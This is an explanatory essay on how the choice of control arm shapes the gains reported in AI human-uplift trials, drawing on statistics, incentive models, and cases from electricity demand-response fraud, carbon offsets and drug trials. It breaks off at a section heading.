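# Measuring gains over a control: how the choice of control can be gamed, and what this means for AI uplift evaluations

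## What a gain over a control is and how the control changes it

Many evaluations report a gain, which is how much better people or machines perform with some intervention than without it. A drug trial compares patients who take the drug with patients who take a placebo, and a trial of an AI model compares people who may use the model with people who may not. The gain depends on both the result of the group that has the intervention and the result of the comparison group, called the control. So whoever designs the control can influence the gain without changing the intervention.

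In AI, studies of this kind are called human uplift studies. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes them as measuring how much access to an AI system changes human performance on a task, compared with what would have happened without access. The paper draws on interviews about 16 studies with 16 people who had run such studies or were running them in mid-2025. Biological risk was the most common subject, and seven of the studies tried in some way to find out whether an AI system could help an attacker do serious harm. Results like these increasingly inform decisions about whether to release a model and with which safeguards.

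Uplift is the change in human performance that access to an AI system causes, relative to a stated control. The change can be zero or negative, which is why Paskov and colleagues call the term a misnomer. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting uses of the word. For example, the UK's AI Safety Institute ties uplift studies to bad actors and real-world harm, while OpenAI has applied the word to the improvement of a model, rather than a person, from one model version to the next.

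### A simple trial

Suppose a company wants to know whether its AI model helps untrained people find the fault in a broken circuit board. It recruits volunteers and randomly assigns half to a treatment arm, which may use the model, and half to a control arm, which may not. The company has to decide what the control arm may use instead, such as a printed manual or a web browser. Everyone gets two hours with a board, and the company measures the share of each arm that finds the fault.

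The draw stops volunteers from picking their own arm. If they could, those who like computers would probably choose the model, and part of the gain would come from their skill. *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), guidance from the FDA, the American drug regulator, explains that randomisation avoids systematic differences between the groups, including differences in characteristics that nobody knows about. Chance differences remain, but they shrink as the arms grow.

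But random assignment doesn't determine what the control arm may use. According to the FDA guidance, the control group shows what would have happened to patients without the test treatment, "or if they had received a different treatment known to be effective". These are different comparisons, and a trial can make either one with equal rigour. A new painkiller might easily beat a placebo but barely beat aspirin. The guidance also warns about unfair comparisons. If investigators give too low a dose of the older drug, it will look worse than it is, even if the randomisation is flawless.

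AI trials can use many different controls. Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues described studies that restrict the control arm to basic internet search or non-AI tools, and others that give it human experts or alternative software. One of them mentioned trials of Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Programmers had autocomplete before Copilot, so the measured effect of Copilot depends on whether the control arm keeps autocomplete. A trial that compares Copilot with a bare text editor could be perfectly randomised and still measure the gain over a situation that few working programmers face.

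Internal validity concerns whether access to the model caused the difference between the arms, and randomisation protects it. Construct validity concerns whether the study's parts correspond to what people want to know about. Paskov and colleagues count a control that misses the relevant counterfactual as a threat to construct validity. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls a sound causal estimate on a badly chosen outcome "a credible answer to the wrong question", and the phrase fits an estimate against a badly chosen control just as well.

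A baseline is any reference point for measuring a gain. It can come from outside the study, such as an older model, a past year or a reference program, and baselines of this kind shift as AI models improve. A control arm is a baseline inside the study, and its members do the same task over the same period as the treatment arm.

### Four ways to state the gain

Write T for the score of the treatment arm and C for the score of the control arm, both as fractions between 0 and 1. Evaluators have at least four ways to turn the two results into a gain:

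- The difference, T − C, in percentage points.
- The ratio, T/C. A ratio of 1 means no gain.
- The share of the remaining gap closed, (T − C)/(1 − C). The control arm fell short of a perfect score by 1 − C, and this measure gives the part of the shortfall that disappears with the intervention.
- The speed-up, which is the time a task takes without the intervention divided by the time it takes with it. It needs times rather than scores.

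Suppose the company runs the circuit-board trial four times, with a different control each time. For simplicity, suppose also that people with the model rely on it for everything, so 60% of them find the fault whatever else they are given.

| What the control arm may use | C | T − C | T/C | (T − C)/(1 − C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the board and a meter | 10% | 50 points | 6.0 | 0.56 |
| A printed manual | 25% | 35 points | 2.4 | 0.47 |
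| Web search | 40% | 20 points | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| Last year's AI model | 50% | 10 points | 1.2 | 0.20 |

The model, the volunteers and the task are the same in every row. The company could truthfully announce that its model makes people six times as likely to find the fault, or 1.2 times as likely, as long as it names the control in each case. Either figure can mislead readers if the company leaves out the control or if they assume a different one.

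Which row is the right one depends on the question. If the company wants to know what its customers will gain, and its customers all have web search, the relevant alternative scores 40% and the honest difference is 20 points. A control that scores below the relevant real alternative is a weak control, and one that scores above it is a strong control. Writing R for the score of that real alternative, the reported difference splits into two parts:

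T − C = (T − R) + (R − C)

With the printed manual as the control, the reported 35 points consist of 20 points of real gain and 15 points that come from taking away the web browser. Separating the two requires knowing R, which usually has to be judged or measured in a further experiment. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, in effect ask for C to be close to R. They want the people without AI to keep web search, documentation and other tools normally available to them, so that the study does not artificially lower unassisted performance.

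The measures respond differently to a change in the control. If the control score C falls by one point and T stays the same, the difference grows by one point. The ratio changes more when C is low. It rises from 1.20 to 1.22 when C falls from 50% to 49%, but from 6.0 to 6.7 when C falls from 10% to 9%, an increase more than 25 times as large. This is because C is the denominator, so halving it doubles the ratio, and a control at 10% halves by losing five points while a control at 50% has to lose 25. (The slope is −T/C², and its size grows without limit as C approaches zero.) The gap share changes more when C is high. A one-point change in C moves it by about half a percentage point near C = 10% and by about 1.6 percentage points near C = 50%.

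At C = 0 the ratio has no finite value. Vaccaro and colleagues, who propose the ratio as the main measure of harmful uplift, treat this case as a "novel-capability flag", meaning that the AI system has enabled people to do something they could not do at all without it, and that the result deserves the highest level of scrutiny. This reading is sensible if the true success rate without AI is zero, but a control arm with no successes is weaker evidence, because the true rate could still be above zero.

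On a task with a maximum score, no arm can score above 100%, so the ratio cannot exceed 1/C. If the control scores 25%, even a perfect treatment arm reaches a ratio of only 4. Vaccaro and colleagues give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that should concern a safety evaluator. If an evaluator used that threshold, a control score above 20% would make it unreachable, however capable the model is.

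Different measures can rank the same two results in opposite orders. Suppose the control arm scores 2% and the treatment arm 8% on a hard task, and they score 50% and 90% on an easier one. The hard task shows the larger gain by ratio (4 against 1.8), but the easier task shows the larger gain by difference (40 points against 6) and by gap share (0.80 against 0.06). None of these comparisons is wrong. Someone worried about a rare catastrophe may care most about the fourfold rise, because each extra success is a disaster, while an employer would probably look at the 40-point difference.

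Speed-up is the control arm's average time divided by the average time of people with the model. If people with the model take 40 minutes, a control arm that takes 60 minutes gives a speed-up of 1.5, and one that takes 120 minutes gives a speed-up of 3. A weak control for this measure is a slow one, and a control that takes 10% longer always makes the speed-up 10% larger. People who never finish complicate the measure because someone must decide what time to record for them. If the trial stops everyone at two hours and records unfinished attempts as 120 minutes, the control's average will be too low whenever its members fail more often, and the speed-up will be too small.

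Many of these difficulties ease when a study reports both T and C, because readers can then calculate whichever measure they prefer. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to specify and justify the control, and to report the effect in its original units with a standardised effect size and a confidence interval. It also provides a template for stating results, in which every claimed change includes the words "compared with" and a named counterfactual. Meeting these requests takes little effort, and a gain reported without this information is hard to interpret.

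### Small arms

So far, C has meant the control's true score, the share that would succeed if the company could test everyone. A real trial tests only a sample, which can be tiny. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that Anthropic ran a misuse trial with groups of eight to ten people, in which the control group had only basic internet resources. Anthropic chose the internet for comparison because it was the most easily accessible alternative.

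Suppose the circuit-board trial's control arm has ten people and a true success rate of 25%. The standard error is the typical distance between a sample's score and the true score. For a share of successes it equals √(C(1 − C)/n), so here it is √(0.25 × 0.75/10) = 0.137, or about 14 points. The control arm would score about 11% if it came in one standard error low and about 39% if it came in one standard error high. With T held at 60%, the low score gives a ratio of about 5.3 and a difference of 49 points, while the high score gives a ratio of about 1.6 and a difference of 21 points. An honest team should expect variation of this size by chance.

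There is a 24% chance that at most one of the ten people succeeds, which makes the ratio 6 or higher, and a 22% chance that four or more succeed, which makes it 1.5 or lower. Nearly half of all such trials would therefore give a ratio that belongs in a quite different row of the table.

If a quarter of people can do a task unaided, about 6% of trials with ten people in the control arm will have no control successes, and hence an infinite ratio. If the true rate is 10%, this will happen 35% of the time. Zero successes out of ten is compatible with a true rate as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. A "novel-capability flag" raised on ten people therefore justifies running a larger trial, but little else.

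The treatment arm's result also varies by chance. At a true success rate of 60%, a group of ten people gives a standard error of about 15 points, which combines with the control arm's error to give about 21 points on the difference. The 95% interval for a measured gain of 35 points then runs from roughly −6 to 76. This trial could therefore show "no significant difference" for a model that more than doubles people's success rate, and a careless reader might take that as evidence of safety.

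Larger studies reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed had 110 participants, and sizes ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000. With 55 people in each arm, the standard error on a 25% control drops to about 6 percentage points, but the ratio still falls from 3.1 to 1.9 as C moves from one standard error below 25% to one above.

The number of people a trial needs also depends on the control. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that safety studies have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, at the conventional 5% significance level. By a standard approximation, the trial in the table would need about 17 people per arm against the 10% control, 45 against the 25% control, 156 against web search at 40%, and 640 against last year's model. A stronger control makes the gain both smaller and harder to detect. If a company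 replaces a weak control with a strong one but keeps the same number of volunteers, it becomes more likely to report that it found no gain.

### Picking one control out of several

Luck in the control arm averages out over many trials, unless someone uses the results to choose which control to report. Suppose the company tries three controls, each with a different printed manual, and the true score with each manual is 25%. With 75 people per control, the standard error on each score is 5 points, so the three measured scores will differ a little by chance. If the company then reports the gain over the lowest of the three, the control score it reports will be on average 0.85 standard errors, or about 4 points, below the true score. A reported control score of roughly 21% instead of 25% falsely raises the difference from 35 to 39 points and the ratio from 2.4 to about 2.9.

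The figure of 0.85 comes from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), a decision analysis paper about a person who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option's estimate tends to be too high, because a lucky error makes an option more likely to be chosen. For three equally good options with independent, normally distributed errors, the average overstatement is 0.85 standard deviations. Because the normal curve is symmetric, the lowest of three controls is too low by the same amount on average. The error grows with the number of options, from 0.56 standard deviations for two to 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. With a standard error of 5 points, a company that picks the lowest of ten equal controls adds almost 8 points to its measured gain, on average, through that choice alone.

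The effect is severe when the arms are small. If each of the three controls has ten people and a true rate of 25%, the lowest score averages about 14%, so using it as the baseline adds about 11 points of false gain.

The direction of the error does not depend on the normal curve, or on the controls being equally good. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that also applies to controls if the signs are reversed. The company chooses the control with the lowest measured score, which may not be the weakest control, the one with the lowest true score. The chosen control's measured score is at most the weakest control's, because the company chose the lowest measurement. Its true score is at least the weakest control's, by definition. Its error, the measured score minus the true score, therefore can't be greater than the weakest control's error. The weakest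 control's error averages zero because its estimate is unbiased, so the chosen control's error averages zero or less.

The effect is smaller when the controls share errors. If one lenient grader marks all three arms, all three scores rise together, and picking the lowest cannot exploit that part of the error. Real differences between the controls also reduce the effect, because chance then has less influence on which one comes out lowest. *The Optimizer's Curse* understated the bias that remains in this case because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the overstatement is 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 first printed. The figure of 0.85 for equal options is unchanged.

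Real differences between controls add a second problem. Suppose the three manuals have true scores of 20%, 25% and 30%, again with a standard error of 5 points. The false gain from chance is now 0.54 × 5, or 2.7 points. But the company will also end up with the worst manual 73% of the time, and that manual may be weaker than anything its customers would use. Chance error and a weak control then both inflate the measured gain. More volunteers would reduce the chance error but make the company more likely to end up with the worst manual.

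This bias can arise without bad intent. A team might run three pilot versions of a control, decide that two had confusing instructions, and keep the third for reasons that seem good at the time. If the scores influenced that decision, the reported gain is still biased. Gaming a control means setting or altering it in order to move the reported gain, so the word is fair only where someone has documented that intent. Arithmetic can't establish intent, but it can show how large a gain selection alone could have produced. The company could use all three controls without this bias by averaging them, which for equally good manuals would reduce the standard error from 5 points to about 3.

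### Who wants a small gain and who wants a large one

Selecting among controls can also make a gain look smaller. Where the standard error is 5 points, a company that reports the highest of three equal controls lowers its gain by about 4 points. AI developers test their models for dangerous abilities, and many have published capability thresholds, which are levels of ability or uplift at which they say they will apply stronger safeguards. A small gain is convenient for these developers, since a large one may bring delay and expense. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses a related kind of limit, stated directly as the likelihood and severity of harm, and lists as one drawback that such limits may create an incentive to produce artificially low risk estimates.

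A company that sells an AI product wants the opposite. It benefits from a weak control, because it would rather tell customers that people do six times as well with the product than 1.2 times as well. The developer and the seller are often the same company, running two sets of trials on one model. In the circuit-board example, both sets could report a treatment score of 60%, but the sales team would prefer the top row of the table and the people responsible for safety would prefer the bottom row.

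## Why a party judged on a gain has reason to adjust the control

A company that wants a larger or smaller gain still has to decide how far to move it. That depends on what each point earns and on the risk that someone notices. Suppose an evaluator, meaning whoever runs the trial and reports the result, earns b for each point by which it shifts the reported gain away from the true one. Suppose also that it expects scrutiny to cost k times the square of the shift, because a slightly weak control attracts little comment while a very weak one invites questions from rivals, journalists and regulators. If the shift is s points, the evaluator expects to come out ahead by

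bs − ks²

This is largest when one more point would cost as much as it earns, which happens at s = b/(2k).

With b = 4 and k = 0.2, in thousands of pounds, the best shift is 10 points. It earns £40,000 and costs £20,000 in expected scrutiny, which leaves £20,000. A shift of 5 points would leave £15,000, and a shift of 20 points would leave nothing. In the circuit-board trial the honest gain over web search was 20 points, so a sales team with these incentives would report 30. A safety team with an equally strong incentive to show a small gain would report 10, which it could get by using last year's AI model as the control.

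The cost grows with the square of the shift, so the first point costs only £200 and earns £4,000. Tougher scrutiny therefore shrinks the shift without removing it. Doubling k halves the shift to 5 points, and doubling it again halves the shift to 2.5. If readers also imposed a fixed punishment for any adjustment, however small, and the expected punishment exceeded the £20,000 that the best shift leaves, the evaluator would do best to leave the control unchanged.

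The model can apply even if nobody does this calculation. A team that questions inconvenient controls and accepts convenient ones may end up choosing the same control as a team that does the calculation.

### Readers who expect a shift

A reader who knows b and k can work out the shift and subtract it. If the evaluator reports a gain of 30 points, this reader subtracts 10 and gets the correct figure of 20. The shift then fools nobody and still exposes the evaluator to scrutiny, but the evaluator has to shift the figure to avoid looking worse than it is. If it reported the true gain of 20, the reader would still subtract 10 and conclude that the gain was only 10.

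*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) models this trap for company managers, who can raise this year's earnings by giving up a larger amount next year, for example by cutting back on service to clients who would have stayed loyal. Investors can't see the sacrifice, but they expect it and mark earnings down by the right amount. Managers make the sacrifice anyway, because investors will mark the earnings down whatever any one manager does. Stein compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides would prefer honest earnings that investors take at face value, but if investors did so, managers would have a reason to inflate them.

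Stein also derives how far the inflation goes. Managers stop when one more pound of earnings today would cost

[(1 + r)/(1 − π)] × [1 + πα/r]

pounds next year. Here r is the discount rate on the company's shares, π is the fraction of their own shares that managers will sell at today's price, and α is the weight that investors put on current earnings when they forecast future ones. Managers who sell nothing stop at 1 + r, which is the efficient point. With r at 10%, π at 10% and α at 0.5, they carry on until the last pound costs about £1.83, although anything above £1.10 destroys value. The waste grows with α, so the more heavily readers rely on a figure, the more it pays to inflate it, even if everyone sees through the inflation. A decision about an AI model that rested on a single trial would have this problem in a strong form.

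The trap depends on the sacrifice being hard to see. Stein points out that managers are least likely to cut the spending that accounts show most clearly, such as plant and equipment. By the same reasoning, an evaluator would rather adjust how well the control arm's manual explains the task, which few reports describe, than ban web search, which every reader would notice.

Real readers seldom know b and k. *Reporting Bias* (Nguyen, 2015) summarises a model by Fischer and Verrecchia (2000) in which the market doesn't observe the manager's objective and so can't adjust perfectly for the bias. Suppose a reader of the circuit-board company's figure can't tell whether the sales team or the safety team chose the control, so the shift is equally likely to be +10 or −10 points. The average shift is zero, so subtracting it doesn't correct the reported figure, which is wrong by 10 points in either case.

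A sensible reader will give such a figure less weight. Suppose the true gains of similar products vary around a known average with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the hidden shift also varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, a report that is 6 points above the average should raise the reader's estimate by only 3. An evaluator whose reward depends on what readers believe then has less reason to shift the result, because each reported point changes the reader's estimate by only half a point. Smaller shifts in turn make the report more trustworthy, so the reader can give it more weight. The two effects balance when the shift's standard deviation is about 6.8 points and the reader gives each reported point a weight of about 0.68. The reader is then not misled on average, but learns less than from an honest report.

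If hidden incentives cause the loss, revealing them should reduce it. *Uncertainty about Managers' Reporting Objectives and Investors' Response to Earnings Reports* tested this using 2006 US rules requiring companies to disclose how they pay their executives. The rules took effect at different times for different companies, so the paper could compare those that had already disclosed with those that had not. Share prices responded more strongly to earnings reports after disclosure, mostly at profitable firms. Investors apparently trusted the figures more once they knew what managers stood to gain. Readers of an AI trial could likewise correct its result better if they knew who chose the control and what that person stood to gain.

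### Choosing a trial that will probably come out well

An evaluator can benefit from its choice of control even if it describes the control openly and reports the trial truthfully. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a model in which one party chooses an experiment and another, who knows exactly how the experiment works, acts on the result.

Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 20% chance that the company's AI model beats web search, and will buy only if that chance reaches 50%. A conclusive trial against web search would produce a sale 20% of the time. The company runs a trial against the printed manual instead. A model that beats web search will certainly beat the manual, and we can assume that a model that doesn't still has a one-in-four chance of beating the manual. The model now passes 40% of the time, 20% because it beats web search and another 20% (a quarter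 of the remaining 80%) because the manual is easy to beat. The model beats web search in half of all passes, so a pass raises the buyer's estimate to 50%, which is just enough for a sale.

The company has doubled its chance of a sale without hiding anything. The buyer doesn't benefit from the trial, because a pass raises the buyer's confidence only to the point where buying and not buying look equally good. If the control were even weaker, fewer than half the passes would be genuine and the buyer would stop buying. This limit depends on the buyer understanding the control. A buyer who didn't realise how poor the manual was would treat every pass as proof, so the company could weaken the control much further.

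*Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) models a researcher who knows things about the subjects that the reader doesn't. The researcher can recruit people who will respond well to the treatment, assign people to an arm according to how they would fare untreated, or report only some of the outcomes. Putting the people with the poorest prospects in the control arm weakens the control without changing what its members may use. Random assignment exists partly to prevent this. The reader in this model expects the manipulation, as Stein's investors do. The harm depends on the method of manipulation, and in some circumstances the reader is better off than with an honest experiment. A biased design can therefore still be useful, but the reader has to know which bias to expect.

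### Baselines that follow past results

When this year's result sets next year's baseline, doing well now makes it harder to show a gain later. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and Weitzman (1980) analysed it in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*. The standard example is a factory whose planners raise its target after a good year.

Suppose the factory earns £100 for each unit above its target, and the planners move each year's target halfway towards the previous year's output. An extra unit this year earns £100, but it also raises next year's target by half a unit, the following year's by a quarter of a unit, and so on, and each rise reduces that year's bonus. At an interest rate of 10%, these later losses come to about £83 in today's money, so the extra unit is worth only about £17. In general, the factory keeps a fraction r/(r + λ) of the bonus, where r is the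 interest rate and λ is the fraction of the gap between the target and the previous year's output that the planners close each year. Managers may therefore not make an effort that they would have made for the full bonus.

The factory may lose real output by holding back, unlike an evaluator who weakens a control. An AI team that expects to report how much its next model improves on its current one has a similar reason to measure the current model less carefully.

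### Electricity

Grid operators pay large customers to cut their electricity use when power is scarce. A meter can't measure how much a customer would have used otherwise, so the operator estimates this baseline and pays for the difference between it and the meter reading. If the baseline is based on earlier days, a genuine cut today lowers tomorrow's baseline, and therefore the payment for the same meter reading.

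ISO New England, which runs the grid in the north-eastern United States, had a rule that solved this problem but created another. *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013), from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the American energy regulator, explains the method. The operator averaged a new customer's hourly use over the first five business days after approval, then updated the average daily, skipping days when it had accepted the customer's offer to cut use. Customers could offer cuts for as little as $50 per megawatt-hour, and the market price was above that for most of 2007. A customer who offered the minimum every day could therefore keep its first five-day baseline more or less indefinitely.

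Lincoln Paper and Tissue, a paper mill in Maine, normally took about 16 megawatts (MW) from the grid and generated some of its own power. On each of its five baseline days in July 2007, it turned a generator down by 3 MW shortly before 7 a.m., when the measured hours began, and turned it back up at 6 p.m., when they ended. This raised its use of grid power during those hours to about 19 MW. The mill then went back to its routine, and the grid operator paid it for a 3 MW cut that came entirely from the raised baseline.

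The replacement power for those five days cost Lincoln about $10,000. Over the next six months the operator paid $445,901 for cuts that FERC found had never occurred, and Lincoln's share was $379,016, about 38 times what it had spent. The method corrected the baseline whenever the operator used current data, but this happened on only a few days, because of a missed deadline or a rejected offer. By February 2008 the baseline had fallen from 19.39 to 17.73 MW.

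Lincoln admitted turning the generator down but denied fraud. It argued that nobody had told it how to set a baseline when it generated some of its own power, that no rule prohibited what it did, and that neither the operator nor the broker that enrolled it had objected. It also said that the generator was unreliable, so a baseline without it fairly represented the mill's future needs. This last argument concerns what the real alternative was. If the generator had been likely to fail, 19 MW might have been a reasonable estimate.

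FERC's staff replied that the generator had broken down only five times in 16 months, apart from planned repairs and periods when the mill was down. FERC noted that running the generator was cheaper than buying power, so turning it down only during the measured hours made no sense except to raise the baseline. Lincoln had also checked with its broker that the baseline would freeze when its offers were accepted. FERC concluded that Lincoln had acted knowingly and ordered a $5 million penalty, rejecting the argument that conduct is fraud only if a specific rule forbids it. Lincoln went bankrupt and settled before a court decided whether the conduct was fraud. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016) records that Lincoln admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied fraud.

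A larger Maine mill, Rumford Paper, did much the same thing. The mill's generator normally met almost all of its 95 MW demand. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), the mill's consultant, Richard Silkman of Competitive Energy Services, developed a plan that depended on running the generator at a lower level while the grid operator measured the baseline. FERC's investigators found that Rumford turned it down by 30 to 40 MW. The mill expected to spend $120,000 on extra power and recover it within a week. It then offered cuts nearly every working day for six months while operating as usual. Consumers paid $3.34 million, of which Rumford received $2.84 million.

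According to the settlement, Rumford's senior managers repeatedly asked the consultants whether the plan was legitimate, and the consultants assured them that it was. Rumford agreed to pay a $10 million penalty and return its $2.84 million, although its bankruptcy reduced the payment to about $3 million. It admitted the facts but, like Lincoln, neither admitted nor denied fraud. Its conduct can still fairly be called gaming, because Rumford accepted that it had followed a plan to alter the baseline to collect payments.

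Competitive Energy Services kept contesting FERC's allegations and, in a statement to the Portland Press Herald, called it "telling" that Rumford had accepted none of them. FERC ordered penalties of $7.5 million against the firm and $1.25 million against Silkman, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Issues Three Civil Penalties Regarding Manipulation of ISO-NE's Demand Response Program* (2013). The two eventually settled for $1,475,000, payable over seven years, according to Portland Press Herald's *Long-running dispute over regional energy market settled* (2020).

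The operator responded quickly, raising the minimum offer from $50 to $121 in February 2008. As a result, it accepted fewer offers and baselines updated more often.

A baseline measured just before the event can be gamed in a different way, by raising electricity use beforehand. PJM, the grid operator for a region that includes Baltimore, let companies compare a customer's use during a cut with its use in the surrounding hours. One such company, Enerwise, managed the cuts at the Maryland Stadium Authority, which owns the city's baseball and football stadiums. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) with Enerwise, PJM required a one-hour test in August 2009. Stadium staff testified that Enerwise had told them to "turn on everything" they could before such events. On the day of the test, they switched on the stadium lights, air handlers and other equipment,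 then switched them off 15 minutes before the test.

The lights inflated the measured cut, but they earned nobody extra money, because Enerwise's customers in the area had together beaten their commitment by more than the lights contributed. The $20,726 of unjust profit that FERC's investigators calculated came from a backup generator that Enerwise had registered even though the stadium couldn't reliably run it. The authority also raised its use before three emergency events in 2010, and witnesses saw the ballpark lit up on a day when the Orioles, the home team, had no game there. PJM refused to apply the same-day baseline to those events, but the stadium had still met its commitment when measured by another method.

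FERC's investigators concluded that Enerwise had given the instruction in order to make the cut look larger than it was. Enerwise paid a $780,000 penalty without admitting or denying a violation. The stadium staff said they had raised their use to follow the procedure Enerwise had taught them and to show the operator their "load profile". People can therefore adjust a control without realizing it, and an investigator can infer little from their good faith about whoever designed the procedure.

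Grid operators also pay for lasting improvements in efficiency. The baseline problem there is to decide whether the payment caused the improvement. In April 2026 FERC ordered American Efficient to pay a $722 million penalty over a project that it found "did not actually cause reductions in energy use". The company denies wrongdoing (Camacho, 2026, *FERC slaps energy efficiency company with record $1.1B fine*).

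### Carbon credits

Carbon markets raise the same question of cause on a larger scale. A project earns credits for the difference between the emissions it reports and the emissions that would have occurred without it. Buyers may then use the credits in place of cutting their own emissions. If the baseline, the estimate of emissions without the project, is too high, the credits permit pollution that no reduction elsewhere has offset.

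HFC-23 is a waste gas from making a refrigerant, and a tonne of it warms the climate more than ten thousand times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. Some plants earned credits for destroying it, and the baseline for those credits depended on how much of the gas they generated. Destroying the gas costs little. At an illustrative price of £1 per credit, each extra tonne would bring in more than £10,000, so a plant could profit by generating waste gas just to destroy it.

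In *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia*, Schneider and Kollmuss (2015) found that every Russian project abating HFC-23 or SF6 (another powerful greenhouse gas) under a Kyoto Protocol scheme raised its waste gas generation to unprecedented levels once it could earn credits by producing more. Higher sales or a badly tuned process could explain a rise at one plant, but a rise at every plant after the same change in incentives is much harder to explain innocently. Unlike Rumford's admissions, though, this evidence comes from production records and timing, and doesn't document what any manager intended.

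Forest projects usually set their baselines by forecast. The developer picks a reference area, measures how quickly it has been losing trees, and predicts how much of the project's forest would disappear without protection. Suppose the forecast is a loss of 1,000 hectares and the forest loses 200. The project claims to have saved 800. If a comparable unprotected forest nearby lost only 300 hectares over the same period, the project saved 100, and the other 700 are the amount by which the forecast was too high.

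West and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation*, made this kind of comparison for projects in several countries. They compared deforestation after each project began with deforestation in a synthetic control, a combination of unprotected areas weighted so that its earlier deforestation resembled the project's. Most of the projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and those that had reduced it did so by much less than their baselines implied.

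Verra, whose standard many of these projects use, objected to the new control, arguing that synthetic controls can miss local causes of deforestation, such as a new road that may put a forest in far more danger than its past suggests. Mitchard and colleagues (2023) argued in a rebuttal, *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, that unsuitable data had produced badly matched comparison areas and that calculation errors had biased the results against the projects. These objections are reasonable, because a synthetic control is itself an estimate. But it uses what happened to other forests during the project, so it can take account of a fall in deforestation across the region, which a forecast made beforehand can't.

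Neither side's evidence establishes why a particular developer chose its baseline. A developer can follow an approved method in good faith and still forecast too much deforestation. The method may also let the developer choose among reference areas, and picking the one with the highest measured forest loss would bias the forecast just as picking the lowest of several controls biases a trial.

### Drugs and waiting lists

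Drug trials are more like AI trials than power stations or forests are, because the sponsor designs a control arm made up of people. When a company compares its drug with a competitor's, it usually chooses both the competing drug and that drug's dose. The FDA guidance warns about doses that are too low, but a dose that is too high can also help the sponsor, by causing side effects in the control arm.

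Heres and colleagues (2006) studied trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other. In the great majority of the company-sponsored trials, the reported overall result favoured the sponsor's drug. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, as the paper is titled, describes three results that could not all be right if the trials measured the same overall benefit in similar patients. They found possible sources of bias in the doses, how quickly doctors raised them, the choice of patients, the statistics and the wording of the reports.

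They considered most of these biases subtle, and their evidence doesn't establish that sponsors intended to distort the results. Companies might also pay mainly for trials they have good reason to expect to win, or publish their successes more readily. The gain from any one dosing decision is hard to isolate because each trial combined several. The pattern does show that the sponsor's identity helped to predict the winner.

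Psychotherapy researchers have no dummy pill, so they often use a waiting list as the control. Half the volunteers get therapy right away, and the others get it after the trial. This is cheap and easier to justify ethically than refusing treatment altogether. But people on the waiting list know that therapy is coming, so they may put off other steps they would have taken, such as seeing a doctor or confiding in a friend.

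Furukawa and colleagues (2014) tested for such an effect in *Waiting list may be a nocebo condition in psychotherapy trials*. A nocebo is something that makes people worse because of what they expect from it. They combined trials of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression using network meta-analysis, which can estimate how a waiting list compares with no treatment from trials that compare therapy with one or the other. People on waiting lists were less likely to improve than people who got no treatment and weren't promised any.

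Suppose 50% of people improve with therapy, 25% with no treatment and 15% on a waiting list. The therapy then appears to add 35 percentage points over the waiting list but only 25 over no treatment. The comparison across trials assumes that the trials had similar patients, and Furukawa and colleagues warned about the quality of the studies and about unpublished results. There is no sign that researchers adopted waiting lists to enlarge their gains, and convenience and concern for patients are enough to explain why an entire field uses a weak control.

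### How AI trials differ

AI evaluators have the same main incentive as all of these parties. Whoever benefits from the gain often sets the control, and the real alternative, the R of the earlier formula, is hard to observe. It is also easy to change the control without reporting it. Waiting lists suggest another danger for AI trials, because volunteers who learn they won't get the AI model may become discouraged and try less hard. The control arm would then score lower than the same people would at home with the same tools.

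A mill earned a little more for every extra megawatt of baseline, so a model with a constant reward per point suits it well. A developer that must add safeguards above a certain gain, however, benefits from a shift only if it brings the measured gain down to the limit or below. Suppose the limit is 15 points, staying at or below it saves £20,000, and scrutiny again costs 0.2 times the square of the shift, in thousands of pounds. A developer with a true gain of 12 has no reason to adjust anything. One with a true gain of 18 would shift by 3 points, at a cost of £1,800. One with a true gain of 26 would need a shift of 11, which would cost £24,200, so it would report honestly.

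Under these incentives, results just below the limit are the most open to doubt. A cluster of results there across hundreds of comparable trials would be evidence of adjustment, but a handful of trials with different tasks and controls can't reveal one. Readers of an AI trial also may not know which team chose the control, and so which way to correct the result, a problem that never arose with the mills.

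Unlike Lincoln, which profited from the baseline it produced, people in a control arm usually gain nothing from a low score. A party adjusting the control in an AI trial is therefore more likely to do so through the trial's design, by changing the tools, the time, the instructions or the choice of people. Designers normally write these down, so if the evaluator publishes them, they are easier to check than a generator's output.

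Intent is harder to prove from a published AI trial than it was for FERC. FERC had hourly meter readings from before, during and after the baseline days, along with internal e-mails and sworn testimony. Lincoln's ordinary use of 16 MW was on record, so investigators could calculate directly how much the baseline was inflated. Someone who reads a published AI trial has a single control score and no record of how the same people would have performed under ordinary conditions. They may be able to argue that the control was weak, but will rarely be able to say why.

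## What can be set in the control arm of an AI misuse trial

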